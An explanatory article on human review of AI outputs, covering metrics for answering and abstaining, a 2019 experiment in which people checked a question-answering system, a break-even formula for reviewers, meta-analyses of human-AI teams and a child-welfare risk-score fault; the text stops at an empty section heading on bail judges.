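# Human correction of AI outputs: gains in recall and errors of over-confidence

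## What a human correction step does and how its results are counted

In human correction of AI outputs, an AI system proposes an answer, a label or a finding, and a human reviewer accepts, changes or withholds it. Organisations add this step where a wrong output would do more than waste a little of someone's time. The reviewer can fix the system's errors, but can also make a correct output wrong or send out an answer to a question that has none. A fair evaluation of the step counts both the corrections and these errors.

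An everyday example is a question-answering system that a company might run over its own documents. When someone types a question, the system searches the documents, pulls out several short pieces of text that might be the answer, and scores each of these candidates. If the best score clears a cut-off, the system answers. Otherwise it abstains, either by giving no answer or by replying "I don't know". The reviewer sees the question and the candidates, perhaps with a few words of surrounding text, and either picks one or abstains too. The cut-off matters because the system may abstain after finding the right answer but scoring it too low. That answer may then be at the top of the candidate list, which only the reviewer sees.

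The same arrangement is used in document labelling. *Abstention Errors and Segment Support in CUAD* (2026) deals with software that searches contracts for particular kinds of clause, such as a non-disparagement clause or a minimum commitment. Around seven in ten of its test questions have no annotated answer, since any one contract lacks many of the clauses on the list. A lawyer who checks the software's output therefore spends much of the time deciding whether there is anything to find. In medical imaging, software marks suspicious areas on a scan, and a radiologist confirms the marks, dismisses them or adds others. A healthy scan is roughly like a question without an answer, but "nothing found" is itself a report on which a doctor will act, whereas a user who gets a blank from a question-answering system only has to look elsewhere.

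### Five outcomes

*Twin Worlds* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses the question "Who is the chief executive of Procter & Gamble?" as an illustration. The case is answerable if one of the passages the system retrieved names the chief executive. A reviewer who gives that name has made a right answer, one who gives another name, such as a predecessor mentioned in the same passage, has made a wrong answer to an answerable case, and one who gives no name has made a false abstention. If the passages discuss only the company's products and partnerships, the case is unanswerable, so a reviewer who gives no name has made a correct abstention and one who gives any name is counted as fooled.

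A question is "unanswerable" if the passages on the screen don't support an answer, even if an answer exists. Procter & Gamble has a chief executive, for example, and a reviewer who knows the name could type it in and be factually right, but would still be counted as fooled if the passages didn't support it. The user downstream can't tell whether the name came from memory or a hunch, which is a reason to count this way even though it may seem harsh.

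The five-way division dates back to at least 2019. *Meta Answering for Machine Reading* (Börschinger, Boyd-Graber and colleagues, 2019), a study in which people checked a question-answering system, used blunter names for the outcomes: right, neg, dead, abstain and fool. The term "fooled" comes from the last of these.

### Precision, recall and F1

Researchers usually condense the five counts into two ratios and then combine the ratios into one number.

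- Precision = right answers ÷ all answers given
- Recall = right answers ÷ all answerable cases
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Precision measures how far a user can trust an answer the system gives. Answering an unanswerable case lowers it, and so does giving a wrong answer to an answerable one. Recall measures the share of available answers that the user gets, and a wrong answer lowers it as much as a false abstention does. *SAGE-QA* (2026), a proposal for grading question-answering systems, makes this point about its own version of recall. (In breast screening, "recall" also means calling a patient back for more tests.) F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. It sits closer to the lower of the two, so a system can't earn a high F1 by answering one easy question correctly and leaving the rest blank.

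An invented example shows how correction changes the counts. A cautious system is given 100 questions, 50 answerable and 50 unanswerable. It answers 40 and abstains on 60. A reviewer then checks all 100, keeps the 40 answers, and picks a candidate answer for 15 of the 60 abstentions. Of those 15 choices, 7 are right, 1 is a wrong answer to an answerable question, and 7 are answers to unanswerable questions.

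| Invented example | System alone | After review |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 28 | 35 |
| Wrong answers to answerable questions | 4 | 5 |
| Fooled | 8 | 15 |
| False abstentions | 18 | 10 |
| Correct abstentions | 42 | 35 |
| Answers given | 40 | 55 |
| Precision | 70% | 64% |
| Recall | 56% | 70% |
| F1 | 62% | 67% |

Recall rises by 14 percentage points because the reviewer has added seven right answers from below the cut-off. Precision falls by about six points because only 47% of the 15 new answers are right, compared with 70% of the old ones. F1 rises, so a table that gave only F1 would show an improvement.

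All of the loss in precision came from the unanswerable half of the questions, where the share that drew an answer rose from 16% to 30% after review. On the answerable half, the system gave 32 answers, 28 of them right, and after review there were 40 answers, 35 of them right, so precision was 87.5% both times. A test made up only of answerable questions would therefore have shown review raising recall without lowering precision. To measure what a correction step does, a test has to include cases where the right action is to do nothing, ideally in about the proportion found in real use, since precision depends heavily on that proportion.

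Some researchers apply the same terms to abstentions instead of answers. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026), a test of whether language models hold back on questions in Arctic science, reports "abstention precision", the share of abstentions that occur where no valid answer was offered. In the invented example, this figure rises from 70% (42 of 60) to 78% (35 of 45), while the ordinary precision of the answers falls. A reader who sees "precision" alone in a paper on abstention should check which of the two measures it refers to.

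### What a single accuracy figure conceals

Accuracy is close to the worst summary for this purpose because it can hide the reviewer's effect. If right answers and correct abstentions both count as successes, the system alone scores 28 + 42 = 70 out of 100, and the system with the reviewer scores 35 + 35 = 70. The score is the same even though the reviewer changed the outcome of 15 cases, with a net result of eight fewer wrong abstentions and eight more wrong answers.

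Many evaluations use a stricter measure of accuracy that gives credit only for right answers and counts every abstention as a failure. By this measure, the reviewer raises the score from 28 to 35, and would raise it further by never abstaining. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, object to the measure because a guess may earn a point and an abstention never can, so a model that guesses outscores one that abstains when it is unsure. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) gives a real example. On a test of short factual questions, two of the company's models had similar accuracy, at 24% and 22%. However, the first answered nearly every question and got 75% of the test wrong, while the second abstained on about half and got 26% wrong.

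A third scoring rule subtracts a point for each wrong answer and gives zero for abstentions. Under this rule the invented system scores 28 − 12 = 16 and the reviewed version 35 − 20 = 15, so the reviewer has made the result slightly worse. The counts in the table are the same under every rule, but each rule penalises a wrong answer differently relative to a blank, and the right penalty depends on the use. Kalai and colleagues remark that making up what an acronym stands for is less harmful than making up the capacity limit of a lift. A reviewer who replaces eight blanks with eight wrong answers might therefore be welcome when the questions are about acronyms but dangerous when they are about lift capacity.

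F1 also has this problem. As *SAGE-QA* points out, its formula leaves out correct abstentions, and an answer to an unanswerable question lowers F1 only by lowering precision. If the example included another 100 unanswerable questions, and the system and the reviewer correctly left them all unanswered, accuracy would rise from 70% to 85% while F1 would not change. The safest practice is to publish all five counts, so that readers can work out any of these measures.

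### A low threshold or too much confidence

The five counts record that the reviewer answered too many unanswerable questions. They can't tell anyone why, and there are two quite different reasons.

A reviewer decides whether to answer in two steps. The reviewer first judges roughly how likely the candidate is to be right, then compares that likelihood with an answer threshold, the probability above which answering seems better than abstaining. Either step can produce too many answers. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) applies this two-stage account, which comes from research on people and animals, to language models, so the account can describe the AI system in the example as well as the person checking it.

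Seven of the reviewer's 15 extra answers were right, and two different kinds of reviewer could have produced that result. One might have put the chance of being right at about 50% for each answer and answered anyway, believing that a blank helps nobody. That reviewer judged the odds almost perfectly but has a low threshold for answering. Another might have been over-confident, feeling 85% sure of every answer. This reviewer could sincerely apply a strict threshold of 80% and still give the wrong answers, because they never felt unsure enough to abstain. The table would have identical rows for both reviewers.

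The second reviewer lacks calibration, the agreement between stated confidence and actual accuracy. If a well-calibrated person gives 100 answers at 70% confidence, about 70 of them are right. Measuring calibration requires knowing how sure the reviewer was each time, which the five outcomes don't record. The usual procedure sorts the answers into bands by stated confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and the share of right answers in each band, and averages the gaps, giving more weight to bands with more answers. Kumaran and colleagues use this figure, the expected calibration error, for language models. Without the bands, too much confidence on hard cases and too little on easy ones could cancel out.

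A good reviewer needs both calibration and the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, which statisticians call discrimination. Someone who said "47%" to each of the 15 questions would be perfectly calibrated over that set but would have no idea which seven answers to keep, and a stricter threshold could only remove all 15 at once. Koriat and Goldsmith (1996), in *Monitoring and Control Processes in the Strategic Regulation of Memory Accuracy*, made a similar distinction for people reporting what they remember. Freedom to withhold an answer generally makes such reports more accurate and less complete, and the size of both effects depends on how strong the incentive to be accurate is and how well people monitor their own knowledge.

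The two faults call for different remedies. A manager can raise a low threshold by making it clear that a wrong answer is worse than a blank. This helps much less when a reviewer is already careful but is sure of wrong answers. That reviewer needs better evidence on the screen, or feedback on past mistakes. A high rate of being fooled is therefore weak evidence of over-confidence unless someone has also asked the reviewers how confident they were.

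### Over-reliance, under-reliance and automation bias

Research on people who decide with AI advice often uses another set of terms, based on the advice instead of the case. Over-reliance is following AI advice that is wrong, and under-reliance is rejecting AI advice that is right. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), which examines how researchers measure both, uses the terms in this broad sense.

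Others define over-reliance more narrowly. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of people and AI answering questions together, counts it only when people who were right adopt an incorrect suggestion. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) also starts with the person's own first decision and checks whether it changes after the advice arrives. It adds that reliance cannot be inferred where the person and the AI agreed from the start. The narrow definition is cleaner, but it requires a record of the first decision. In an ordinary correction step, the reviewer sees the AI's output straight away, so there is no first decision to compare with and only the broad definition applies.

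Neither definition fits the invented example very well. On seven unanswerable questions, the system correctly abstained, but the reviewer overrode it by choosing and believing one of the system's own candidates. This can be called under-reliance if "the advice" means the system's final decision, or over-reliance if it means the list of candidates. The five outcomes avoid this difficulty because they depend only on what the material contained and what the reviewer finally did.

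Automation bias is a tendency in a person, not a count of results. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, describe it as relying too much on automated outputs while discounting information that contradicts them. It can lead people to act on a system's bad advice or overlook a problem that the system failed to flag. A lawyer checking contracts might confirm a clause that the software highlighted by mistake, or skim a page because the software left it unmarked and miss a clause it should have highlighted. A single error of either kind doesn't establish the bias, because the lawyer may have read the page carefully and misjudged the wording, as could have happened without the software.

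## The 2019 experiment in which people checked a question-answering system

The term "fooled" comes from an experiment at Google Research in which Börschinger and colleagues asked five people to review a question-answering system's answers. They called the task "meta-answering" because the reviewer answers a question using only what another answerer has found. In their abstract, they report that people who see a small snippet of text around each candidate answer can outperform the system by improving recall. This was true of the best of the five reviewers, but the average reviewer had a lower F1 than the system in every version of the experiment, and also had lower recall when shown no surrounding text.

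### What the reviewers saw

The questions came from Natural Questions, a collection of real Google searches. Each search is paired with a Wikipedia page that ranked high in its results, and human annotators marked the answer on the page if they found one. They found no answer for 51% of the questions. The system was built on BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. Given a question and its page, it scored short stretches of the page as possible answers. It could only copy one continuous stretch, so it couldn't write an answer in its own words or combine two parts of a page.

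A text-based screen showed reviewers the question, the page's title and a menu. They could view up to 20 candidate answers, one at a time from the highest-ranked down, and then either chose one or abstained. For "who built the first temple for god in jerusalem", the top candidate was "Solomon", and the next was a longer piece of the same phrase that also named his kingdom. The system could use the whole page, but the reviewers never saw it, so they had only general knowledge and a few fragments of text to go on.

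The same five people worked under three conditions, with a random sample of 100 questions for each.

- **Answers only.** The reviewer saw the question and the bare candidates. Asked "what culture region is Germany a part of" and offered "Central Germany", a reviewer could use common sense to see that a country isn't part of its own middle, but had nothing else to go on.
- **With context.** Each candidate came with about five words of the page on either side. If the question was who JoJo is in *Horton Hears a Who*, the candidate "Jesse McCartney" appeared just before the words "as JoJo, the Mayor's son".
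- **With new questions.** The reviewer could also type questions to two other systems, one of which searched all of Wikipedia while the other read the original page. Someone unsure about Jesse McCartney could ask which part he played.

### The average reviewer and the best one

The best person in this table is the one of the five who did best in that condition.

| Condition | Who answered | Precision | Recall | F1 |
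|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | System | 56.4 | 45.7 | 50.5 |
| | Average person | 40.7 | 41.1 | 40.6 |
| | Best person | 39.4 | 48.8 | 43.6 |
| With context | System | 60.1 | 47.2 | 52.9 |
| | Average person | 48.9 | 50.9 | 49.8 |
| | Best person | 52.7 | 59.1 | 55.7 |
| With new questions | System | 67.2 | 56.4 | 61.4 |
| | Average person | 54.5 | 56.7 | 55.5 |
| | Best person | 60.1 | 66.8 | 63.3 |

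Human precision was below the system's in every case. The average person's recall was 4.6 points lower than the system's with answers only, 3.7 points higher with context, and about the same (0.3 points higher) with new questions. The best person gained 3.1, 11.9 and 10.4 points of recall in the same three conditions. So only one person in five clearly gained recall, and only when shown more than the answers alone.

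Converting precision and recall into counts of right and wrong answers makes it easier to see how many answers changed. Recall gives the number of right answers per 100 answerable questions, and dividing recall by precision gives the total number of answers on the same scale. With context, the system gave 47 right and 31 wrong answers per 100 answerable questions. The average person gave 51 right and 53 wrong, and the best person gave 59 right and 53 wrong. The wrong answers include any given to questions that had no answer. The next table gives the change from the system in each condition. The figures for the average person are approximate because they are calculated from averaged percentages.

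| Change per 100 answerable questions | Average person: right | Average person: wrong | Best person: right | Best person: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | −5 | +25 | +3 | +40 |
| With context | +4 | +22 | +12 | +22 |
| With new questions | 0 | +20 | +10 | +17 |

With context, the best reviewer made as many extra mistakes as the average one but found three times as many extra right answers. I would have expected the best reviewer to be the most careful of the five, but the figures don't support that. Whether 12 more right answers are worth 22 more wrong ones depends on how much each matters to the user.

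Each condition gave reviewers more information but used a different sample of questions, so the raw scores aren't directly comparable. The average person's F1 rose from 40.6 to 49.8 to 55.5, but the system's own F1 also rose, from 50.5 to 52.9 to 61.4, although the system hadn't changed. The average person was 9.9 points behind the system with answers only, 3.1 behind with context and 5.9 behind with new questions. Context seems to have helped a good deal, but the freedom to ask questions may not have added anything.

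Comparing the reviewers with the original annotators gives a different result. Börschinger and colleagues scored the annotators by holding out one annotator's answer and marking it against the others'. The annotators, who had seen the whole page, got F1 scores of 51.5, 57.2 and 50.9 on the three samples. The average reviewer scored 10.9 points below them on the first sample, 7.4 below on the second and 4.6 above on the third. The third sample was evidently easier for the system and harder for the annotators, and with 100 questions it's hard to say which comparison to believe. The paper's discussion doesn't settle this because it contradicts the table beside it. According to the discussion, the average person beat the system when new questions were allowed, but in the table the average person scored 55.5 and the system 61.4.

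### Recovered, fooled and falsely withheld

Reviewers most often improved on the system by answering questions on which it had abstained. For the question "when did colour tv come out in uk", the system ranked "1967" first but gave no answer because the score fell below its cut-off. To supply the answer, a reviewer only had to recognise that 1967 was a sensible date.

The question about Britain's entry into the Second World War would look almost the same to a reviewer. The snippet said that on 3 September, after Germany ignored a British ultimatum, Britain and France declared war. Most of the reviewers answered "3 September". These reviewers counted as fooled because the annotators' accepted answers didn't include that date and the system had abstained. Britain did declare war on that day. Börschinger and colleagues suppose that the annotators saw some ambiguity in when war was declared,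 but many readers would agree with the reviewers.

Other answers that fooled reviewers were real mistakes. Asked when a character called Stefan "turns his humanity back on" in the eighth season of a vampire series, reviewers chose the end of a particular episode. They accepted it because it was the right kind of answer (a moment in an episode) and its snippet, which contained the words "humanity to save her", shared a distinctive word with the question. But characters in the series can turn their humanity on or off, and reviewers couldn't tell from a few words of context which had happened.

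Either the system or the person could cause a false abstention. For "when were the winnie the pooh books written", the accepted answer consisted of two separate pieces of the page, one with the date 1926 and the other with 1928. The system could offer only one continuous piece, so the full answer was never on the list and no reviewer could have chosen it. More generally, when reviewers can only choose among the system's candidates, their recall can't exceed the share of answerable questions for which the system lists the right answer.

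By asking new questions, reviewers could in principle find answers beyond the list. The system answered "who plays eddie's father on blue bloods" with Eric Laneuville. A reviewer who asked further questions could learn that Laneuville had directed several episodes and that the actor was William Sadler, who appears only in the sixth season. The scoring was based on the page attached to the question, which covered an earlier season, so it presumably gave no credit for Sadler's name, and the reviewer could best use the discovery by withholding Laneuville's name.

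Reviewers agreed with each other more than with the system. Kappa measures agreement on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect. The highest kappa between two reviewers was near 0.7, compared with 0.5 to 0.6 between reviewers and the system. This suggests that many of the errors came from what was on the screen rather than from one careless reviewer. A second reviewer who saw the same snippet about the ultimatum would probably have given the same date.

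### A machine in the reviewer's place

Börschinger and colleagues also trained a machine to do the reviewer's job with the same few words of context. It considered the system's top five candidates and had two trained parts. One estimated the probability that a candidate was right, given the question and three snippets as background. The other chose the snippets. It started with those of the top three candidates, then went through the remaining ones and swapped in a new snippet whenever that seemed to make the background more useful. In training, one set of snippets counted as more useful than another if it led the first part to assign a higher probability to a candidate's true label, "right" or "wrong". Finally, the machine chose the candidate with the highest probability, or abstained if that probability was below a cut-off.

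The reader that supplied its candidates was an improved version of BERT. On 7,830 questions, the machine reviewer changed that reader's results as follows.

| | Reader alone | With machine reviewer | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 1,793 | 1,807 | +14 |
| Wrong answers | 1,216 | 1,030 | −186 |
| Correct abstentions | 3,765 | 3,876 | +111 |
| False abstentions | 1,056 | 1,117 | +61 |

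The human reviewers answered more often than the system and were wrong more often. The machine answered 172 fewer questions than the reader did, and nearly all of its benefit came from giving fewer wrong answers. It found very few answers that the reader had missed.

The gain was also smaller on fresh questions. The table covers the development questions, which the researchers had used to choose the machine's settings. On those, precision rose from 59.5% to 65.4% while recall fell from 51.9% to 51.7%. On the separate test questions, precision rose from 63.1% to 64.8% and recall from 51.4% to 52.8%. The resulting F1 of 58.2 was the best for any single system on the public leaderboard in September 2019, but only 1.6 points above the reader alone. These percentages can't be compared with the human ones because the machine's official scoring required the answer to come from the right place on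 the page, whereas the human experiment required only the right words.

The direction of the difference is still informative, though it arose partly because the machine reviewer's cut-off was tuned. Following the usual practice with these readers, the researchers tried different cut-offs on the development questions and kept the one that gave the best score. The five people had to decide for themselves how sure to be. The researchers remark that few questions in the collection are neither too easy nor too hard, which rewards caution, and a machine can learn this from the labels more easily than a newcomer can. Reviewers made choices but never rated their confidence, so the results could reflect either misplaced certainty or a willingness to accept answers they were unsure of, and they don't show that people are over-confident by nature.

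### Small samples and disputed labels

About half of each 100-question sample had an answer, so one question was worth roughly two points of recall. The average reviewer's 3.7-point gain with context amounts to fewer than two questions. The best reviewer's 11.9 points amount to about six, but choosing the top scorer of five after seeing the results overstates the gain, because the top score is partly luck. The evidence for the extra wrong answers is stronger. The average reviewer added between 20 and 25 wrong answers per 100 answerable questions in all three conditions, on three different samples, while the change in right answers was negative in one condition, positive in another and close to zero in the third.

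A larger doubt concerns the labels, since a reviewer is "wrong" only according to how other people marked the question. In *Natural Questions* (Kwiatkowski, Palomaki and colleagues, 2019), five annotators look at each evaluation question and its page. If at least two of them mark an answer, the question counts as answerable, and any answer that at least one of them gave is acceptable. If only one finds an answer, the question counts as unanswerable, and a reviewer who gives that same answer is counted as fooled.

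This matters because annotators often disagree about whether a question has an answer. *Challenges in Information-Seeking QA* (Asai and Choi, 2020) reports that two annotators of the same question agreed on this about 79% of the time. Some of the "unanswerable" questions Asai and Choi examined had an answer on the page that the annotators had overlooked, such as who played Will Smith's girlfriend in *Independence Day*. The human reviewers ran into the same fault. For "who plays the goblin king in the hobbit", the collection supplies the page of Barry Humphries, the correct answer, but marks no answer on it.

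The marked answers are open to dispute too. Kwiatkowski and colleagues report that four experts checked a sample of the short answers and judged 51% clearly correct, 16% wrong, and 33% correct but debatable. They say an annotator would be justified in either marking a debatable answer or leaving it out. Whether a reviewer who answers such a question counts as right or fooled may therefore depend on which annotators looked at it.

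Exact matching also makes scores depend partly on luck. Reviewers in the human experiment got no credit for "the 2nd century" as the date when the crucifix became a symbol of Christianity, although "in the 2nd century" was acceptable. In a separate exercise, Kwiatkowski and colleagues asked 25 annotators where blood goes after it leaves the right ventricle. Six wrote "to the lungs", four "the lungs" and four "lungs", six used a more anatomical phrase, and five thought that no short answer would do. If five of the 25, chosen at random, had supplied the official labels, "lungs" would have matched at least one of them only about 60% of the time.

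I doubt that noise in the labels affected the system and the five reviewers equally, even though both were scored against the same labels. The system's reader had trained on Natural Questions, which contains more than 300,000 examples marked by the same pool of annotators, and could pick up their habits, such as how much of a phrase they tend to mark and which kinds of question they leave blank. Asai and Choi trained a model that saw only the question, and it still correctly predicted whether there was an answer 73% of the time, compared with 59% for always guessing the more common outcome. The reviewers had no such training, so some of their apparent errors must be departures from the annotators' conventions. The vampire question shows that not all of them are, but nobody can say how many without marking the reviewers' answers again.

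A similar gain in recall was possible with a later system. Asai and Choi tested a reader that was among the best on this collection in January 2021, and told it which questions had a short answer. Its recall on short answers rose from 49.9% to 62.5%. So for about one in eight answerable questions, the reader had a right answer that it would otherwise not have returned, which is close to what the best human reviewer recovered in 2019.

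The harm that reviewers did is harder to generalize, because about half the questions here were unanswerable. The balance can also be reversed, as in the trivia tournament in *AI, Take the Wheel*, where teams missed correct AI suggestions (3.9% of opportunities) more often than they abandoned a right answer because of a misleading one (1.7%). Reviewers today also judge whole paragraphs written by the system, instead of a ranked list of short fragments copied from a page.

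## When a reviewer repairs more outputs than they damage

Whether a reviewer improves an AI system's accuracy depends partly on how often the system is already right. Suppose a reviewer fixes 30% of the wrong outputs and spoils 5% of the right ones. That reviewer raises accuracy if the system is right 70% of the time, but lowers it if the system is right 95% of the time, because there are then few errors to fix and many right outputs to spoil.

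### The break-even condition

Let a be the AI's accuracy. Let f be the repair rate, the share of its wrong outputs that the reviewer makes right, and b the damage rate, the share of its right outputs that the reviewer makes wrong. After review, the right outputs are those that were right already and survived, plus those that were wrong and got fixed:

accuracy after review = a(1 − b) + (1 − a)f

Subtracting a leaves the change that the reviewer makes, (1 − a)f − ab. Review helps when this is above zero, which rearranges to:

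f / b > a / (1 − a)

The right-hand side is the ratio of correct outputs to wrong ones. A system with 95% accuracy produces 19 correct outputs for each wrong one, so its reviewer repairs more outputs than they damage only if they are more than 19 times as likely to fix a wrong output as to spoil a correct one.

The table applies the 30% repair rate and 5% damage rate, a ratio of 6, to systems of different accuracy. The last column gives the damage rate at which a reviewer who fixes 30% of errors would leave accuracy unchanged.

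| AI accuracy | Accuracy after review | Break-even f / b | Highest tolerable damage rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 75.5% | 2.3 | 12.9% |
| 80% | 82.0% | 4 | 7.5% |
| 90% | 88.5% | 9 | 3.3% |
| 95% | 91.75% | 19 | 1.6% |
| 99% | 94.35% | 99 | 0.3% |

In 1,000 outputs from the 70% accurate system, this reviewer fixes 90 errors and adds 35. In 1,000 from the 95% accurate system, the reviewer fixes 15 and adds about 48. The reviewer fixes more errors than they add only when the system's accuracy is below f / (f + b), or about 86%, where f is the share of wrong outputs they fix (30%) and b is the share of correct outputs they damage (5%).

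The invented question-answering system got 70 of 100 cases right, counting correct abstentions. Its reviewer repaired 7 of the 30 wrong outputs (23%) and damaged 7 of the 70 right ones (10%). The repair rate was 2.3 times the damage rate, which is the break-even ratio for this system, so accuracy stayed at 70%.

As a baseline, a reviewer who changes yes-or-no outputs at random has equal repair and damage rates, because changing a wrong answer always fixes it. Random changes therefore help only when the AI is right less than half the time. With more than two possible answers, they do worse, because the reviewer can replace one wrong answer with another.

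The reviewer's rates in the table stay fixed as the AI improves, which is unlikely in practice. A better system has probably stopped making the obvious mistakes, so its remaining errors may be harder to spot, which would lower f. Reviewers may also learn to change a good system's outputs less often, which lowers both f and b. This reduces the harm but doesn't remove it, because halving both rates leaves their ratio unchanged. In both cases, a repair rate measured on an older model is a poor guide to the rate on a newer one.

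Measuring f and b requires the AI's output, the final output and the right answer for every case. Accuracy before and after review gives only the net change. For example, the machine reviewer that Börschinger and colleagues trained in 2019 raised the number of correct outcomes on 7,830 questions from 5,558 to 5,683. That gain of 125 could be the result of 125 repairs and no damage, or of 425 repairs and 300 correct outputs made wrong.

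### When errors have different costs

The condition so far treats every error as equally bad. Suppose instead that each repair saves a cost R and each act of damage adds a cost D. Review then pays when:

f / b > a / (1 − a) × D / R

If contract software is right 95% of the time, a reviewer with a ratio of 6 lowers its accuracy, because the required ratio is 19. But a missed clause could leave the company liable, while a clause flagged by mistake only wastes a colleague's time, so a repair might do ten times as much good as an act of damage does harm. The required ratio then drops to 1.9, and the reviewer is well worth having. For this reviewer, any multiple above about 3.2 would be enough. The same calculation counts against reviewers who replace harmless blanks with confident wrong answers, because an act of damage then does more harm than a repair does good.

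The calculation should also include the reviewer's time. If the AI is 95% accurate and the reviewer repairs 30% of its errors, they have to read about 67 outputs for each error they fix, before subtracting any correct outputs they damage. That much review may be reasonable for scans but excessive for product descriptions.

### What the pooled experiments found

Few experiments report repair and damage rates, but many compare people, AI and the two together. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 such comparisons from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input, which is close to a correction step. On average, the combination did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.23).

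Hedges' g is the difference between two average scores divided by the spread of the individual scores (their standard deviation), with a small correction for small samples. If people alone average 70 points, people with AI average 75, and the standard deviation is 10, g is about 0.5. Dividing by the standard deviation puts experiments that measured accuracy, quality or speed on one scale. If scores follow a bell curve with the same spread in both groups, a g of 0.64 means the average person with AI scores higher than about 74% of people without it. Converting g back into percentage points requires the original standard deviation, so g alone can't be used in the break-even formula.

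"The better of the two" is a demanding baseline because a combination can't beat it by averaging. If the AI scores 80% and the person 60%, averaging gives 70%, above the person but below the AI. The combination can beat both only if the person and the AI make different mistakes and the person knows whose judgement to take in each case. The baseline also has a slight statistical advantage, since the higher of two noisy averages tends to be an overestimate. It also assumes that an organisation knows in advance which performer is better and is free to use that one alone. Where law or ethics rules out full automation, Vaccaro and colleagues accept the person alone as a sensible baseline. They add that in radiology or bail decisions, a person who prevents a few very harmful errors may be worth including even if average accuracy drops.

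People and AI together outperformed either alone when people were better than the AI (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). This fits the arithmetic, since a stronger AI raises the ratio a reviewer has to reach, but the reviewer's skill also seems to matter. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to trust the AI.

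They illustrate this with earlier experiments that used the same screen, the same pool of participants and AI systems that were 73% accurate on their different tasks. People identified fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy alone, not far above the 50% expected from guessing, and with 69% accuracy when they had the AI. On pictures of birds, people's accuracy was 81% alone and 90% with the AI.

The AI was 73% accurate in both cases, so the break-even ratio was 2.7 in both. To raise accuracy from 73% to 90%, the bird-watchers must have fixed at least 63% of the AI's errors, and more if they spoiled any correct outputs. The people judging hotel reviews must have spoiled at least 5% of the AI's correct outputs, or about 17% if they fixed 30% of its errors. A repair rate is therefore specific to a person and a task, and a good record on one task is weak evidence of how well someone will do on another.

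Most of the systems in the 2024 analysis were classifiers that predate today's language models. In October 2026, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone repeated the analysis for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis*, using an almost entirely different set of studies, and found much the same pattern. Across 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53, 95% CI 0.45 to 0.61), but worse than whichever was better, people alone or AI alone (g = −0.35, 95% CI −0.52 to −0.18).

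The negative figure is based on much less evidence, because only 171 of the effect sizes, from 54 experiments, came with a measurement of the AI alone. Researchers may be more likely to measure the AI alone when they expect it to do well, which would make the combination look worse than it usually is. When Vaccaro and colleagues removed eight outlying experiments, the effect shrank from −0.35 to −0.20 but stayed clearly below zero.

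The results behind both averages also vary widely. I², the share of the variation between results that chance in sampling can't explain, was 97.7% in the 2024 comparison with the better performer and 93.8% in the update. Some combinations of people and AI did very well and others very badly, for reasons the researchers could only partly identify. An average of −0.35 across essay writing, programming and diagnosis is therefore little help in deciding whether a particular company should have a particular person check a particular system. The update also includes work that isn't correction in the sense meant here, such as drafting a story with a chatbot.

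The update also calls for caution because AI agents did most of the work. They searched 15,495 records, kept 2,403 after reading titles and abstracts, kept 420 of those after reading the full papers, and extracted the numbers. The three researchers checked samples of 30 papers at each stage. They also had an AI agent from a different company's model family audit further samples of 30. It agreed with 90% of the decisions on abstracts and 83% of those on full papers, and found no wrong means, standard deviations or sample sizes in the extracted data. These checks are reassuring about copying errors but are weaker evidence on missed studies and misread designs, because 30 papers is a small sample and different models can misunderstand the same paragraph in the same way. Vaccaro and colleagues describe their checks as a sanity check and call for larger, independent audits. The agreement with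 the 2024 result, which people produced by hand, is probably the better reason to believe the main pattern.

### Child-welfare screeners and a faulty risk score

Experiments with volunteers do not show how experienced staff act when making real decisions. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) draws on a rare opportunity to study such decisions, created by a software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Screeners on the county's child-welfare hotline decide which calls to send for investigation. From August 2016, a tool gave them a risk score from 1 to 20, calculated from records of earlier welfare contacts, criminal justice and health services. It also marked the highest-risk calls as mandatory investigations, which screeners could decline only with a supervisor's approval.

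For some time, database queries wrongly returned zeros for parts of a family's history, so some of the scores shown to screeners were wrong, though most were still equal or close to the correct value. For 11,802 calls in which the screener had a real choice, the researchers calculated the correct scores and compared them with the ones the screener had seen.

Screeners were good at noticing scores that were too low. Among calls with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they sent almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher for investigation, compared with about 30% of the others. When a call should have carried the mandatory label, they sent it forward at about the same rate whatever score was displayed, even when the error was more than 12 points. Investigators' later decisions support the screeners' judgement. They opened a case for more than half of the underestimated calls sent forward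 from the 11–15 band, compared with 15% of the other calls.

Screeners were worse at noticing scores that were too high. They sent overestimated calls forward about as often as correctly scored ones, except in the top band, where they sent forward 66% of all calls marked mandatory and 57% of the mislabeled ones. They therefore rejected 43% of the wrong labels and a little under 34% of the right ones.

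That difference shows some ability to tell wrong labels from right ones, but it doesn't meet the break-even condition if the recalculated label counts as the right answer. With those rates, repairs would outnumber damage only if about 40% of the mandatory labels were wrong, and the closeness of most scores suggests that the true share was far lower. But the recalculated label isn't the right answer, because it measures only one kind of risk. A screener may have a good reason to turn down a high-risk call, such as a recent investigation of the same family. The study shows that experienced staff didn't follow the score blindly, but it can't show whether those overrides did more good than harm, because nobody knows how the rejected calls would have turned out.

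The screeners didn't ignore the tool either. Before it was introduced, they sent forward 58% of the calls that would have received a mandatory label. Afterwards they sent forward 71%, while the share of all calls they sent forward stayed near 45%. The share of investigations that led to a new case rose from 18% to 21%. As De-Arteaga and colleagues acknowledge, a before-and-after comparison can't establish which features of the arrangement produced these improvements.

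### Judges who overrode a bail algorithm

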